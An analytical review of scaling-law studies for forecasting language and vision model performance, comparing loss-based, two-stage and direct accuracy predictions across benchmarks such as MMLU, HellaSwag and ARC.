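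The curves are also useful for choosing between designs. CLIP was better than MaMMUT at small scale, but MaMMUT overtook it at or near 10^19 to 10^20 FLOPs on all three public datasets tested, for both classification and retrieval. A developer who compared the two only in small runs would have picked CLIP, which does worse at larger scale. SigLIP, a popular variant of CLIP, scaled no better than the original when both were trained on the same data.

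*Model Steering* (2025) also uses scaling laws to support a training method, in which an existing model guides a new one. It fits plain power laws like those of Cherti and colleagues, and finds that error falls more steeply with compute for its method than for standard CLIP training. The steeper slope is encouraging within the measured range, but plain power laws let predicted error fall toward zero, so they are a poor basis for predicting how large the advantage will be at much greater scale.

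Including a limit doesn't settle such comparisons either. Nezhurina and colleagues repeated their fits with a constant learning rate, which cuts the compute needed by 98% because one long run per model supplies measurements at many training lengths. MaMMUT again overtook CLIP at about the same point, but its limiting ImageNet error rose from 7.6% with the usual schedule, which lowers the learning rate during training, to 19.8% with a constant rate. CLIP's rose only from 11.1% to 12.1%. Extending the constant-rate curves puts CLIP back in the lead at roughly 10^22 FLOPs, while the curves for the usual schedule keep MaMMUT ahead.

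## Can average accuracy be predicted from loss, and does that extend to single tasks?

Researchers can forecast a language model's average accuracy over a suite of benchmarks fairly well from its loss if the training text stays the same, but their forecasts for individual benchmarks are often much worse. The main evidence comes from two studies of the same 46 tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, forecast an average over 17 of them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sorted all 46 by the shape of their individual curves. Both findings can be true, despite the contradictory-sounding titles, because an average can be smooth even when many of the individual curves are irregular.

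### The 104 models

Gadre and colleagues wanted to predict benchmark results as well as loss, including for over-trained models, which are trained on more tokens per parameter than is optimal for their compute. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public text datasets: C4 (138 billion tokens), RedPajama (1.15 trillion) and RefinedWeb (600 billion).

To choose the designs, they first trained 435 small models on about 20 tokens per parameter. They kept four, with 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters, whose losses were at or near the lowest for their compute. They then trained these four designs on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, going only as high as each text collection allowed without repetition. Only nine of the 104 models have more than 411 million parameters. Six of these have 1.4 billion and three have 6.9 billion.

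Their formula for loss is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with the same exponent, α, for model size and data. If M is the token-to-parameter ratio D/N, then C = 6ND implies that N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6). Substituting these gives

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η), where η = α/2

For a fixed M, the bracket is a constant, so the formula is a power law in compute with a limit. Changing M moves the curve up or down but doesn't change its slope. The measured losses followed this pattern except at 5 tokens per parameter.

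### From loss to average error

When Gadre and colleagues plotted average error against loss on held-out C4 text, the points followed a simple curve:

Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here Err is the error rate averaged over the tasks with equal weight, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. At very high loss the error is close to ε. As the loss falls, the term e^(−γL) grows exponentially, so each equal drop in loss reduces the error more than the last. Since perplexity is e^L, the average error is also a power law in perplexity.

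Together, the two formulas give a two-stage prediction. Gadre and colleagues fitted the four constants of the loss formula to five models. Four were the small designs trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth was the smallest design trained on 320. To fit the three constants of the error formula, they added a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28 billion tokens.

An earlier version of the study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), lists the fitted constants. For RedPajama they are

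L = 1.84 + (212·M^0.136 + 367·M^(−0.136))·C^(−0.136)

Err = 0.857 − 2.21·e^(−0.715·L)

Putting some of the models into these formulas gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Used in the fit? | Loss | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 0.22 billion | yes | 5.41 | 81% |
| 411 million | 8.2 billion | yes | 3.17 | 63% |
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | error formula only | 2.79 | 56% |
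| 1.4 billion | 900 billion | no | 2.54 | 50% |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | no | 2.46 | 48% |

The smallest model's error of 81% is what random guessing would give on these tasks. The error falls by about 8 points per nat of loss between the first two rows, and by about 24 points per nat between the third row and the last.

The formulas also imply that, even with unlimited compute, the loss would not fall below 1.84 or the average error below about 26%. Six small models are too few to establish such limits, so the formulas are a poor basis for forecasts far beyond the runs in the table.

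### Which tasks are in the average

The 46 tasks come from LLM Foundry, MosaicML's evaluation suite. They include reading comprehension, trivia, arithmetic, law school admission questions and 15 tasks from BIG-Bench. Many of them are too hard for small models, so Gadre and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points or more above chance on it. This left 17 tasks. MMLU was dropped because the models scored close to chance on it.

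The rule is reasonable for forecasting because it depends only on small models, which are available before the large run. But it selects tasks that small models have already begun to learn, and accuracy on these should be the easiest to extrapolate. The average over these tasks therefore doesn't help a developer predict when a model will begin to solve harder problems.

The result did not depend heavily on the choice of 17 tasks. With all 46 tasks in the average, the forecast for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still within 3% of the measured error. The relative error stayed below 10% for thresholds up to about 35 points above chance, and rose sharply at 40 points, when few tasks remained. However, a task on which every model guesses adds almost a constant to the average, so the 46-task average is easy to forecast partly because much of it hardly changes.

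### The two forecasts

Training the six models that Gadre and colleagues used in their fits took 2.7 × 10^20 FLOPs in total, less than a twentieth of the compute for either target model. They forecast the average error of the target with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion RedPajama tokens, to within 0.05% of its value. Their forecast for the over-trained target, which had 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, was off by 3.6%, or about 1.8 percentage points.

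The 0.05% relative error involves some luck. With an average task error of 48%, the forecast missed by about 0.02 points, but a single extra correct answer on one of the 17 tasks, which has only 32 questions, would move the average by 0.18 points. The same forecast for models trained on C4 and RefinedWeb had relative errors of 0.14% and 2.94%. Even a relative error of 3% is much better than assuming no progress, because predicting that the average task error would stay at 56%, the level of the largest model used in the fit, would have been off by about 17%.

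The result also depends heavily on that largest fitted model. When Gadre and colleagues left it out, the RedPajama forecast's error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, which is more than half of the improvement they were trying to predict. Loss forecasts fitted to only the five small models were still within 0.7% for both targets. Predicting accuracy therefore required about ten times as much compute as predicting loss, probably because the smallest models perform so close to chance that they provide little information about the error curve.

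Both targets are small, each with less than a fortieth of GPT-3's compute. Gadre and colleagues also tested only pretrained models, so their results don't cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

On single tasks, the same method did far worse. The table shows the relative error of the forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter models:

| Task | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
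| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| OpenBook QA (elementary science) | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| HellaSwag (most plausible ending) | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

The single-task forecasts were also unstable. Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter model reduced the HellaSwag error on RefinedWeb from 82% to 6.5%, but raised the OpenBook QA error on C4 from 17% to 96%. Each curve has three constants fitted to only five or six points, so one model can largely determine the forecast. Gadre and colleagues leave accurate forecasts of single tasks to future work.

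### What averaging smooths and what it hides

Averaging reduces random noise. If each of 17 tasks has an independent random error of 2 points, their average has an error of about 0.5 points, because the errors partly cancel. Averaging also smooths real jumps when they happen at different scales. In this invented example, four tasks each jump once from 20% to 60%, while a fifth gets steadily worse:

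| Model | A | B | C | D | Average of A to D | E | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 55% | 35% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 45% | 49% |
| 5 (largest) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 56% |

The average of A to D rises by exactly 10 points with each model, although no task improves gradually. Someone with results for the first three models could forecast this average perfectly for the last two, but would have no sign that C and D were about to jump. Adding task E lowers the slope from 10 points per model to 7, but the line stays straight and doesn't show that one ability is declining.

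Similarly, Gadre and colleagues' 17-task average includes a BIG-Bench task on computer science algorithms, whose error changes in a step. It also includes CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, whose curve changes direction.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's Seed team, measures how AI agents improve as they spend up to 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, so the horizontal axis is working time instead of model size. The curves for single tasks have long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and setbacks. The average over all 134 follows an S-shaped curve with an R² of at least 0.997 for each of five models, and the fitting error falls steadily as more tasks are averaged. Part of the smoothness comes from fitting the best score so far, which can't go down.

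An average can be as hard to forecast as the tasks in it, or harder. If all four tasks in the table had jumped at model 4, the average would have jumped too. In one set of forecasts, Heineman and colleagues used models with up to one billion parameters to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's loss on each task, and then its accuracy from that loss. Their forecast for the average over all 30 tasks was off by 2.3%, but the errors for several single tasks were smaller, including 0.5% for PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Their forecast for the average over six mathematics tasks was off by 46%, compared with 39% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Small models can solve very few of these problems, so accuracy on all the mathematics tasks probably starts to improve only in models larger than those used for the fit, and averaging the tasks doesn't help.

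### Six kinds of curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho used the results that Gadre and colleagues had published for all 46 tasks. They plotted performance on each task against loss and sorted the curves into six classes:

| Class | What happens to performance as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
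| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example by rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves overall, but the points are widely scattered |
| Trendless | It shows no clear change |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then rises steeply, more like an S-shaped curve than a line |

Of the 46 tasks, 18 (39%) were predictable, and the other 28 fell into the remaining five classes. Gadre and colleagues' error formula uses the same transformation that defines the predictable class, so roughly 39% of the tasks individually follow the law that describes the average.

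The selection rule for the average does not isolate these 18 tasks. CommonsenseQA passed the rule because at least one small model scored well above chance, but Lourie, Hu and Cho classify its curve as nonmonotonic. Scoring above chance shows that a model has begun to learn a task, but larger models may not keep improving along a simple curve.

### How much weight the 39% can bear

Lourie, Hu and Cho arrived at the 39% by sorting whole curves by their shape. They give no numerical threshold for how close a fit has to be, so another researcher might draw the line between "predictable" and "noisy" elsewhere. They also did not fit curves to small models and test them on larger ones, so the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts, though later papers sometimes treat it as one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), for example, cites it as evidence that "only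 a minority of downstream scaling laws extrapolate reliably".

Real forecasts could succeed less than 39% of the time, because a forecaster has to classify the curve before seeing the large models. For HellaSwag, for example, Lourie, Hu and Cho describe a clear scaling law when they plot all the models, yet the forecasts from six models were off by 26% to 82%.

The 39% is probably too low for larger models. Of the 104 models, 95 have at most 411 million parameters, and models of that size mostly guess on law school admission questions and MMLU. A curve that shows no trend over this range may still rise at larger sizes. Chinchilla, a far larger model, scored well above chance on MMLU.

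Small test sets can also make a regular curve look irregular. Fifteen of the 46 tasks have fewer than 300 questions. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 2.9 points with 300 questions and 8.8 points with 32, the size of the two smallest tasks. Some of the noisy curves may reflect the number of questions more than how models learn. Incorrect official answers are another possible cause. LLM Foundry's version of SIQA (a test about social situations) had them, so a better model could score lower on it. Lourie, Hu and Cho say they excluded SIQA for this reason, although their 18 and 28 tasks add up to the full 46.

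Lourie, Hu and Cho's treatment of S-shaped curves is more debatable. They count breakthrough tasks as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate. This is right when all the available models are on the flat part of the curve, but an S-shape may be quite predictable once some models have left it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* describes S-shaped accuracy curves on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag with a formula that predicts accuracy directly from compute using only two fitted constants. Changing the scoring rule can also turn some breakthrough curves into gradual ones.

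The figure also depends on which tasks are in the suite. The 46 tasks are not a random sample of benchmarks, since a third come from BIG-Bench and several appear in two versions, such as HellaSwag with and without worked examples. If they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 53%.

Even allowing for these objections, irregular curves are common among well-known benchmarks at this scale, so a good forecast of average accuracy is no evidence that any one task in the average is predictable. This result does not undermine Gadre and colleagues' forecasts, since Lourie, Hu and Cho did not test averages.

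### Changing the validation text

A curve of accuracy against loss also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using held-out C4 text and code in 100 programming languages as separate validation sets.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two training sets give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
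| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns show the same models and benchmark scores, and only the models' positions on the horizontal axis change. C4 contains very little code, so models trained on it predict code badly. Suppose a C4 model and a RedPajama model both score 50% on HellaSwag and have a loss of 2.8 on web text, but the C4 model has a loss of 2.0 on code and the RedPajama model has 1.2. On a plot against code loss, the C4 model reaches 50% at a much higher loss, so C4 looks like the better training set for HellaSwag even though the two models score the same.

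The reversal therefore complicates comparing training sets at equal loss. A developer choosing between C4 and RedPajama can avoid it by comparing benchmark scores at equal compute. It matters less for forecasts within one training set. Gadre and colleagues measured loss on held-out text from C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, and the average error followed an exponential curve each time. They recommend fitting each training set separately because the curves differed between them.

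Even within one training set, some validation texts work badly because the loss on them is hard to forecast. For models trained on C4, which is filtered for English, forecasts of the loss on German text were within 7.6% of the actual value. On programming languages, the errors were often large for the bigger and longer-trained models. Gadre and colleagues do not know why German was so much easier, and suggest that scaling laws may need to account for how training and test texts differ.

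### Changing the test setup

To see whether a task keeps its shape in another study, Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with DataDecide, a 2025 collection of models by Magnusson and colleagues. The two projects share ten tasks and some of the same training sets. From DataDecide they took 200 saved models with 20 million to one billion parameters, most of them from partway through training, and measured their loss on C4. At least three tasks changed shape:

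| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | DataDecide models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, but with a different shape and amount of noise |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | Accuracy rises | No clear trend |
| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy changes direction | Accuracy follows a clean scaling law |

BoolQ appears trendless in the DataDecide models because they cover too narrow a range of losses for the trend to be visible. The trend appears over the wider range covered by Gadre and colleagues' models. The same task can thus go from "trendless" to showing a clear trend without any change in how models learn it, which is another reason not to treat the 39% as a fixed property of the benchmarks.

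CommonsenseQA is harder to explain. LLM Foundry offers fewer answer options for it than OLMES, the evaluation suite used for DataDecide, so its chance level is higher. The suites also differ in their prompts, the number of worked examples, and whether they use the cloze or lettered format. Small models often do little better than chance in the lettered format, so the format alone could change the early part of the curve. But the models' architecture and training differ too. Finding out which difference matters would require testing the same models under both suites, changing one setting at a time.

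## Is it better to predict accuracy directly or through an intermediate loss?

Both methods can forecast accuracy to within a few per cent, and neither is always better. Researchers at Apple found that a direct formula with two constants per benchmark beat two-stage prediction on models with up to about seven times the compute of those used in the fit. Other researchers have achieved similar errors with two-stage prediction when extrapolating much further. A loss also provides some information while accuracy is still at chance, though this helps less than it seems to.

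### From scale to loss to accuracy

Gadre and colleagues used the loss on general web text as their intermediate step. Forecasts of single benchmarks often use the task loss instead, which measures how improbable the correct answers are under the model. The evaluator gives the model a question followed by its correct answer, takes the negative logarithm of the answer's probability and divides it by the answer's length in bytes. If a 30-byte answer has a probability of 2^(−24), the task loss is 24/30 = 0.8 bits per byte.

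*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this approach to forecast the accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model. Meta trained small models with the best split between parameters and tokens, and fitted a line relating their task loss to training compute. It then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, from task loss to accuracy. This second fit also included the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute and so provided points further up the curve. The published example covers one benchmark, ARC Challenge.

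Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, applied the method to eight benchmarks and to models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They predicted task loss with the Chinchilla formula and accuracy with a sigmoid:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Acc = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L0)))

For MMLU, the fitted versions are

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

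Acc = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

At a very high loss, the second formula gives an accuracy of 26%, close to the 25% expected by chance. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives a loss of 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.75 bits per byte, which the second converts to an accuracy of about 51%. The model scored about 49%. Bhagia and colleagues' own forecast missed by 0.6 points, so rounding the constants for publication shifts the result by two or three points.

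### Model ladders

Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models. It has four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The two targets were OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The ladder used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs in total, which is 3.2% of the smaller target's compute, 1.3% of the larger one's, and less than 1% of the two combined.

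The second step can be fitted to many more data points than the first. Models saved partway through training fell on the same accuracy-versus-task-loss curve as finished models, so Bhagia and colleagues could fit each sigmoid to about 1,400 points. They smoothed the points and added an artificial one with zero loss and perfect accuracy, which kept the curve sensible on noisy benchmarks.

The table shows relative errors. The third column gives the error of the sigmoid when it receives the target's true loss.

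| Benchmark | Loss, 7B target | Accuracy from true loss, 7B | Full forecast, 7B | Full forecast, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
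| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

The forecasts for the first four benchmarks were within about two percentage points for both targets. On ARC-Challenge they were 10 to 11 points too low. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

The errors of the two steps can add up or cancel. They added up on ARC-Challenge, but on PIQA and Social IQa the full forecast was more accurate than either step alone. An error in the predicted loss also changes the accuracy forecast more where the sigmoid is steeper. At the sigmoid's steepest point, a loss error of 0.01 bits per byte changes the forecast by 2.3 points on HellaSwag but only 0.5 points on CommonsenseQA, which is why a large error in the CommonsenseQA loss had little effect on the forecast.

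Fluctuations in the task loss can give a developer some warning of a bad forecast. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much this loss fluctuated over the last ten saved versions of their largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, including two they had left out of the main set as too noisy, the fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter target. Reducing the ladder's compute to 0.1% of the target's raised the forecast error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%.

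### Which loss to use

Task loss measures only the probability of the correct answer, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. A model may give the correct answer a higher probability than before and still get the question wrong if the probability of a wrong answer has risen more. Bhagia and colleagues therefore tried a loss that compares the correct answer with the alternatives. When they supplied its true value, it predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.75%, compared with 3.6% for task loss. But the full forecasts for MMLU became much worse, missing by 9 to 10 points.

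But this loss varies over a very narrow range. On PIQA, it is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that scores 83%. A 0.6% error in the first step became a 2.9% error in the forecast for the larger target. An intermediate measure therefore has to be easy to forecast as well as closely related to accuracy.

Loss on C4 web text did surprisingly well, reducing the average error from 3.8 to 2.0 points for the smaller target and from 4.2 to 3.5 for the larger, mainly by improving the forecasts for the two ARC benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss, partly because it gave better forecasts on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have more than 10,000 questions each and are the least affected by noise. Web text may also have little in common with a benchmark on an unusual subject.

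### Early direct forecasts

Direct prediction skips the loss and fits a curve from compute to the benchmark result. OpenAI did this in 2023 to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a programming test. According to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, OpenAI fitted a power law to results from smaller models and extrapolated it over a thousandfold increase in compute.

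OpenAI predicted the mean logarithm of the pass rate rather than accuracy. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but the mean logarithm corresponds to a rate of 30% because it gives more weight to the hard problem. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even though the overall trend was smooth.

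*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that Finnveden and Owen extrapolated benchmark scores from either loss or compute, using straight lines and sigmoids. Owen's 2024 sigmoids have become a standard baseline for direct prediction. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, such a curve is flat at chance, rises most steeply halfway between chance and its upper limit, and then flattens again.

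### A law with two constants

Krajewski and colleagues published the most detailed case for direct prediction in December 2025. They trained 130 models, using up to 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens, on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks covering science, common sense, trivia, mathematics and programming. Their main analysis uses models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

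They began with a one-break BNSL in compute and looked for something simpler. Removing the break leaves a power law with a limit, which cannot describe accuracy that speeds up before it slows down. They found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law instead:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they estimated the chance level by averaging the scores of ten tiny models. This estimate sometimes differed from the score expected from random guessing. For PIQA, which has two options per question, it was 53% instead of 50%.

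Suppose chance is 25%, α is 0.2 and a model trained with 10^20 FLOPs scores 40%. Its rescaled accuracy is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2, and −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Every hundredfold increase in compute divides this negative logarithm by 100^0.2, or 2.51.

| Compute (FLOPs) | −log Q | Q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 4.04 | 0.02 | 26.3% |
| 10^20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 40.0% |
| 10^22 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 64.5% |
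| 10^24 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 83.1% |
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 92.8% |

The curve, plotted against the logarithm of compute, is steepest when Q is 1/e, or 37% of the way from chance to a perfect score. It therefore rises from chance more abruptly than a sigmoid and approaches a perfect score more slowly. Near a perfect score, −log Q is almost equal to the rescaled error, 1 − Q, so the error follows a plain power law there.

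This also means that the law has no limit below 100%, even on a benchmark with faulty questions. When Krajewski and colleagues added a constant for the limit, the forecast error on HellaSwag fell from 3.7% to 1.0%, and the fitted limit was a plausible 91% after rescaling. On WebQS, a set of factual questions, the error fell from 7.3% to 1.3%, but the fitted limit was 51%, which they consider unlikely to be right. An accurate short-range forecast is therefore poor evidence that the fitted limit is correct.

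### The direct law against BNSL and two-stage prediction

To compare the methods, Krajewski and colleagues fitted them to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean relative errors in their summary table are 2.0% for the direct law, 2.7% for BNSL, and 6.4% and 6.7% for two-stage prediction with a sigmoid and a straight line, respectively. In the worked example above, increasing compute 6.7-fold from 10^22 FLOPs would raise accuracy from 64.5% to 73.4%, so predicting no change would give a relative error of 12%.

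The benchmark-by-benchmark results are less favourable to the direct law:

| Benchmark | Direct law | BNSL |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| PIQA | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| HellaSwag | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Average of these five | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| WebQS | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| TriviaQA | 6.2% | 10.1% |
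| LAMBADA | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| GSM8K | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| HumanEval | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| LBPP (programming) | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Krajewski and colleagues describe the summary figures as averages over all the benchmarks, but the figures match the averages of only the first five. The two-stage figures probably cover the same five. Over all twelve, the direct law and BNSL are almost equal, and each has the lower error on six. The direct law's lead on the first five depends on ARC-Easy, without which BNSL would be slightly ahead. The better argument for the direct law is that it needs only two constants to do about as well as BNSL does with six.

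The lead over two-stage prediction is larger. Krajewski and colleagues attribute it to compounding errors, in which a small error in the predicted loss becomes a larger one in accuracy. They write that the two-stage curves often fitted the training data better and failed only when extrapolated, but their summary table shows worse fits for the two-stage methods. R² on the fitted points was 0.974 and 0.943 for those methods, compared with 0.986 for the direct law and 0.993 for BNSL. If the two-stage curves already fitted the smaller models worse, compounding during extrapolation cannot be the whole explanation.

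A stronger two-stage method might have done better in the Apple comparison. Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts had an average relative error of about 6%, about the same as the two-stage forecasts there, but they extrapolated much further. Their targets used about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder model, while the Apple targets were at most 6.7 times beyond the cutoff. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks and models differ.

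Krajewski and colleagues also tried longer extrapolations by lowering the cutoff to as little as 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. The direct law needed less compute in the fit than the two-stage methods to keep its average error below 10%. These averages combine targets just above the cutoff with distant ones, so they do not give the error at 200 times the cutoff.

Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about direct prediction. They merged their two formulas into one that predicts accuracy from N and D, and found it less robust. The merged formula did worse on four of the eight benchmarks, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve did not depend on model size. It has seven constants, compared with two in the Apple law, and they had only 16 points to fit it to, because without a loss they could not use the models saved during training. The results are compatible if direct prediction works well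 with a simple formula and badly with a flexible one fitted to few models.

### Model size, data and repeated attempts

A law in compute alone holds only for one token-to-parameter ratio. To cover others, Krajewski and colleagues gave model size and data separate terms:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

With their constants for HellaSwag, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens should score 76.7%. Halving the parameters and doubling the tokens keeps training compute the same and lowers the predicted score to 75.4%. A developer can weigh this drop of 1.3 points against the lower cost of running the smaller model. To test this version, they held out the runs with the most compute and all those with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio. The mean relative error on these runs was 6.4%.

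They also modelled pass@k, the chance of solving a programming problem within k attempts. On HumanEval, −log(pass@k) fell roughly as a power of k, and it fell faster for models trained with more compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier studies that found the same power law in k. Krajewski and colleagues combined the effects of compute and attempts in one formula:

log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

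The last term lets extra attempts help some models more than others. If a model solves 20% of problems with one attempt and −log Q falls as k^(−0.3), it should solve 45% with ten attempts and 67% with a hundred. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to data from smaller models with at most 32 attempts, its mean relative error on the remaining data was 7.9%.

It is unclear why the power law in k holds. If a model solves a given problem with probability q per attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − q)^k, which shrinks exponentially in k. The power law probably comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty, but Krajewski and colleagues do not settle the explanation.

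### When the training recipe changes

A curve that predicts accuracy directly from compute describes one way of training a model. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 instead of their data mixture, the same formula fitted eight benchmarks well, but the models scored at chance on code and mathematics. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore have very different accuracies, but a formula that contains only compute predicts the same accuracy for both.

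*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) predicts accuracy directly from training compute and prompt length. Its formula multiplies a term for each, since extra worked examples help only a model that can use them. The paper fits the formula to twelve versions of two Llama 2 models and tests it on five other models. On common-sense questions, the formula underestimated the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-2B by 26 points, while its error for the larger Gemma-2-9B was 5 points. The fitting data came from only two base models, so they contained little information about the effect of compute and none about how Google's training differed from Meta's.

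An intermediate loss can reflect such differences. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, used one to choose a mixture of training data. Because a benchmark such as MMLU tests several abilities, they predicted performance on each of 14 benchmarks by passing a weighted sum of losses on more than 200 validation sets through a sigmoid. They then predicted how that sum would change with the mixture and the model's size. Fitting so many weights takes a lot of data, but each training run supplies many saved models to fit on. Compared with earlier methods, the chosen mixture raised the benchmark performance of a 55-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model by up to 3%, and the search took half the compute.

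### Does a loss help when accuracy is at chance?

The loss keeps improving while a small model is still guessing, which is the usual defence of two-stage prediction. But this helps only with the first step, predicting the loss. To fit the second step, from loss to accuracy, a forecaster needs models that already score above chance. Without them, the forecaster can see that accuracy is flat at high losses but can't tell at what loss it will begin to rise. Meta could use Llama 2 to fill this gap, but that option isn't available to a developer without larger models from a similar recipe.

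Bhagia and colleagues faced this problem when they switched MMLU from the cloze format to the lettered format, in which small models guess. They instead fitted the sigmoid to early checkpoints of the target models, and their forecasts were within 0.4 points. But this required about half of the smaller target's training run and a quarter of the larger one's, so the forecasts came too late to inform the decision to start training.

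Even a well-fitted sigmoid may not be enough to forecast accuracy well. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested two-stage prediction on a series of models with ten compute budgets. One version included the larger models when fitting the sigmoid, as if their losses and accuracies were already known. The sigmoid fitted well, but when enough of the larger models were left out of the first, loss-prediction step, the predicted losses were slightly wrong and the accuracy forecasts were poor.

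Direct prediction does not solve this problem either. Krajewski and colleagues left models near chance out of their fits, so their law also needs some models that have begun to learn the task. Predicting through a loss therefore has an advantage only when a forecaster can take the curve from loss to accuracy from stronger models.

### Proxy metrics from expert solutions

A proxy metric is a measurement that stands in for accuracy. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues calculate such metrics from worked solutions written by human experts or strong models. They run each solution through the model being tested and record its predictions at every token. One metric is the share of tokens in the solution that were among the model's five most probable choices. Others give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model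 is uncertain. Combining ten measurements with eight weighting schemes gives 80 metrics.

A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict many of the expert's steps, so these metrics can distinguish between models that all score at chance. One metric, measured on models with as few as 4 million parameters, identified the better of two training datasets for a one-billion-parameter model in more than 85% of pairs, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. A combination of the metrics ranked 18 reasoning models on benchmarks left out of the fit with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss on web text. Ranking is easier than forecasting accuracy, though, because it does not require a curve that maps the metric to accuracy.

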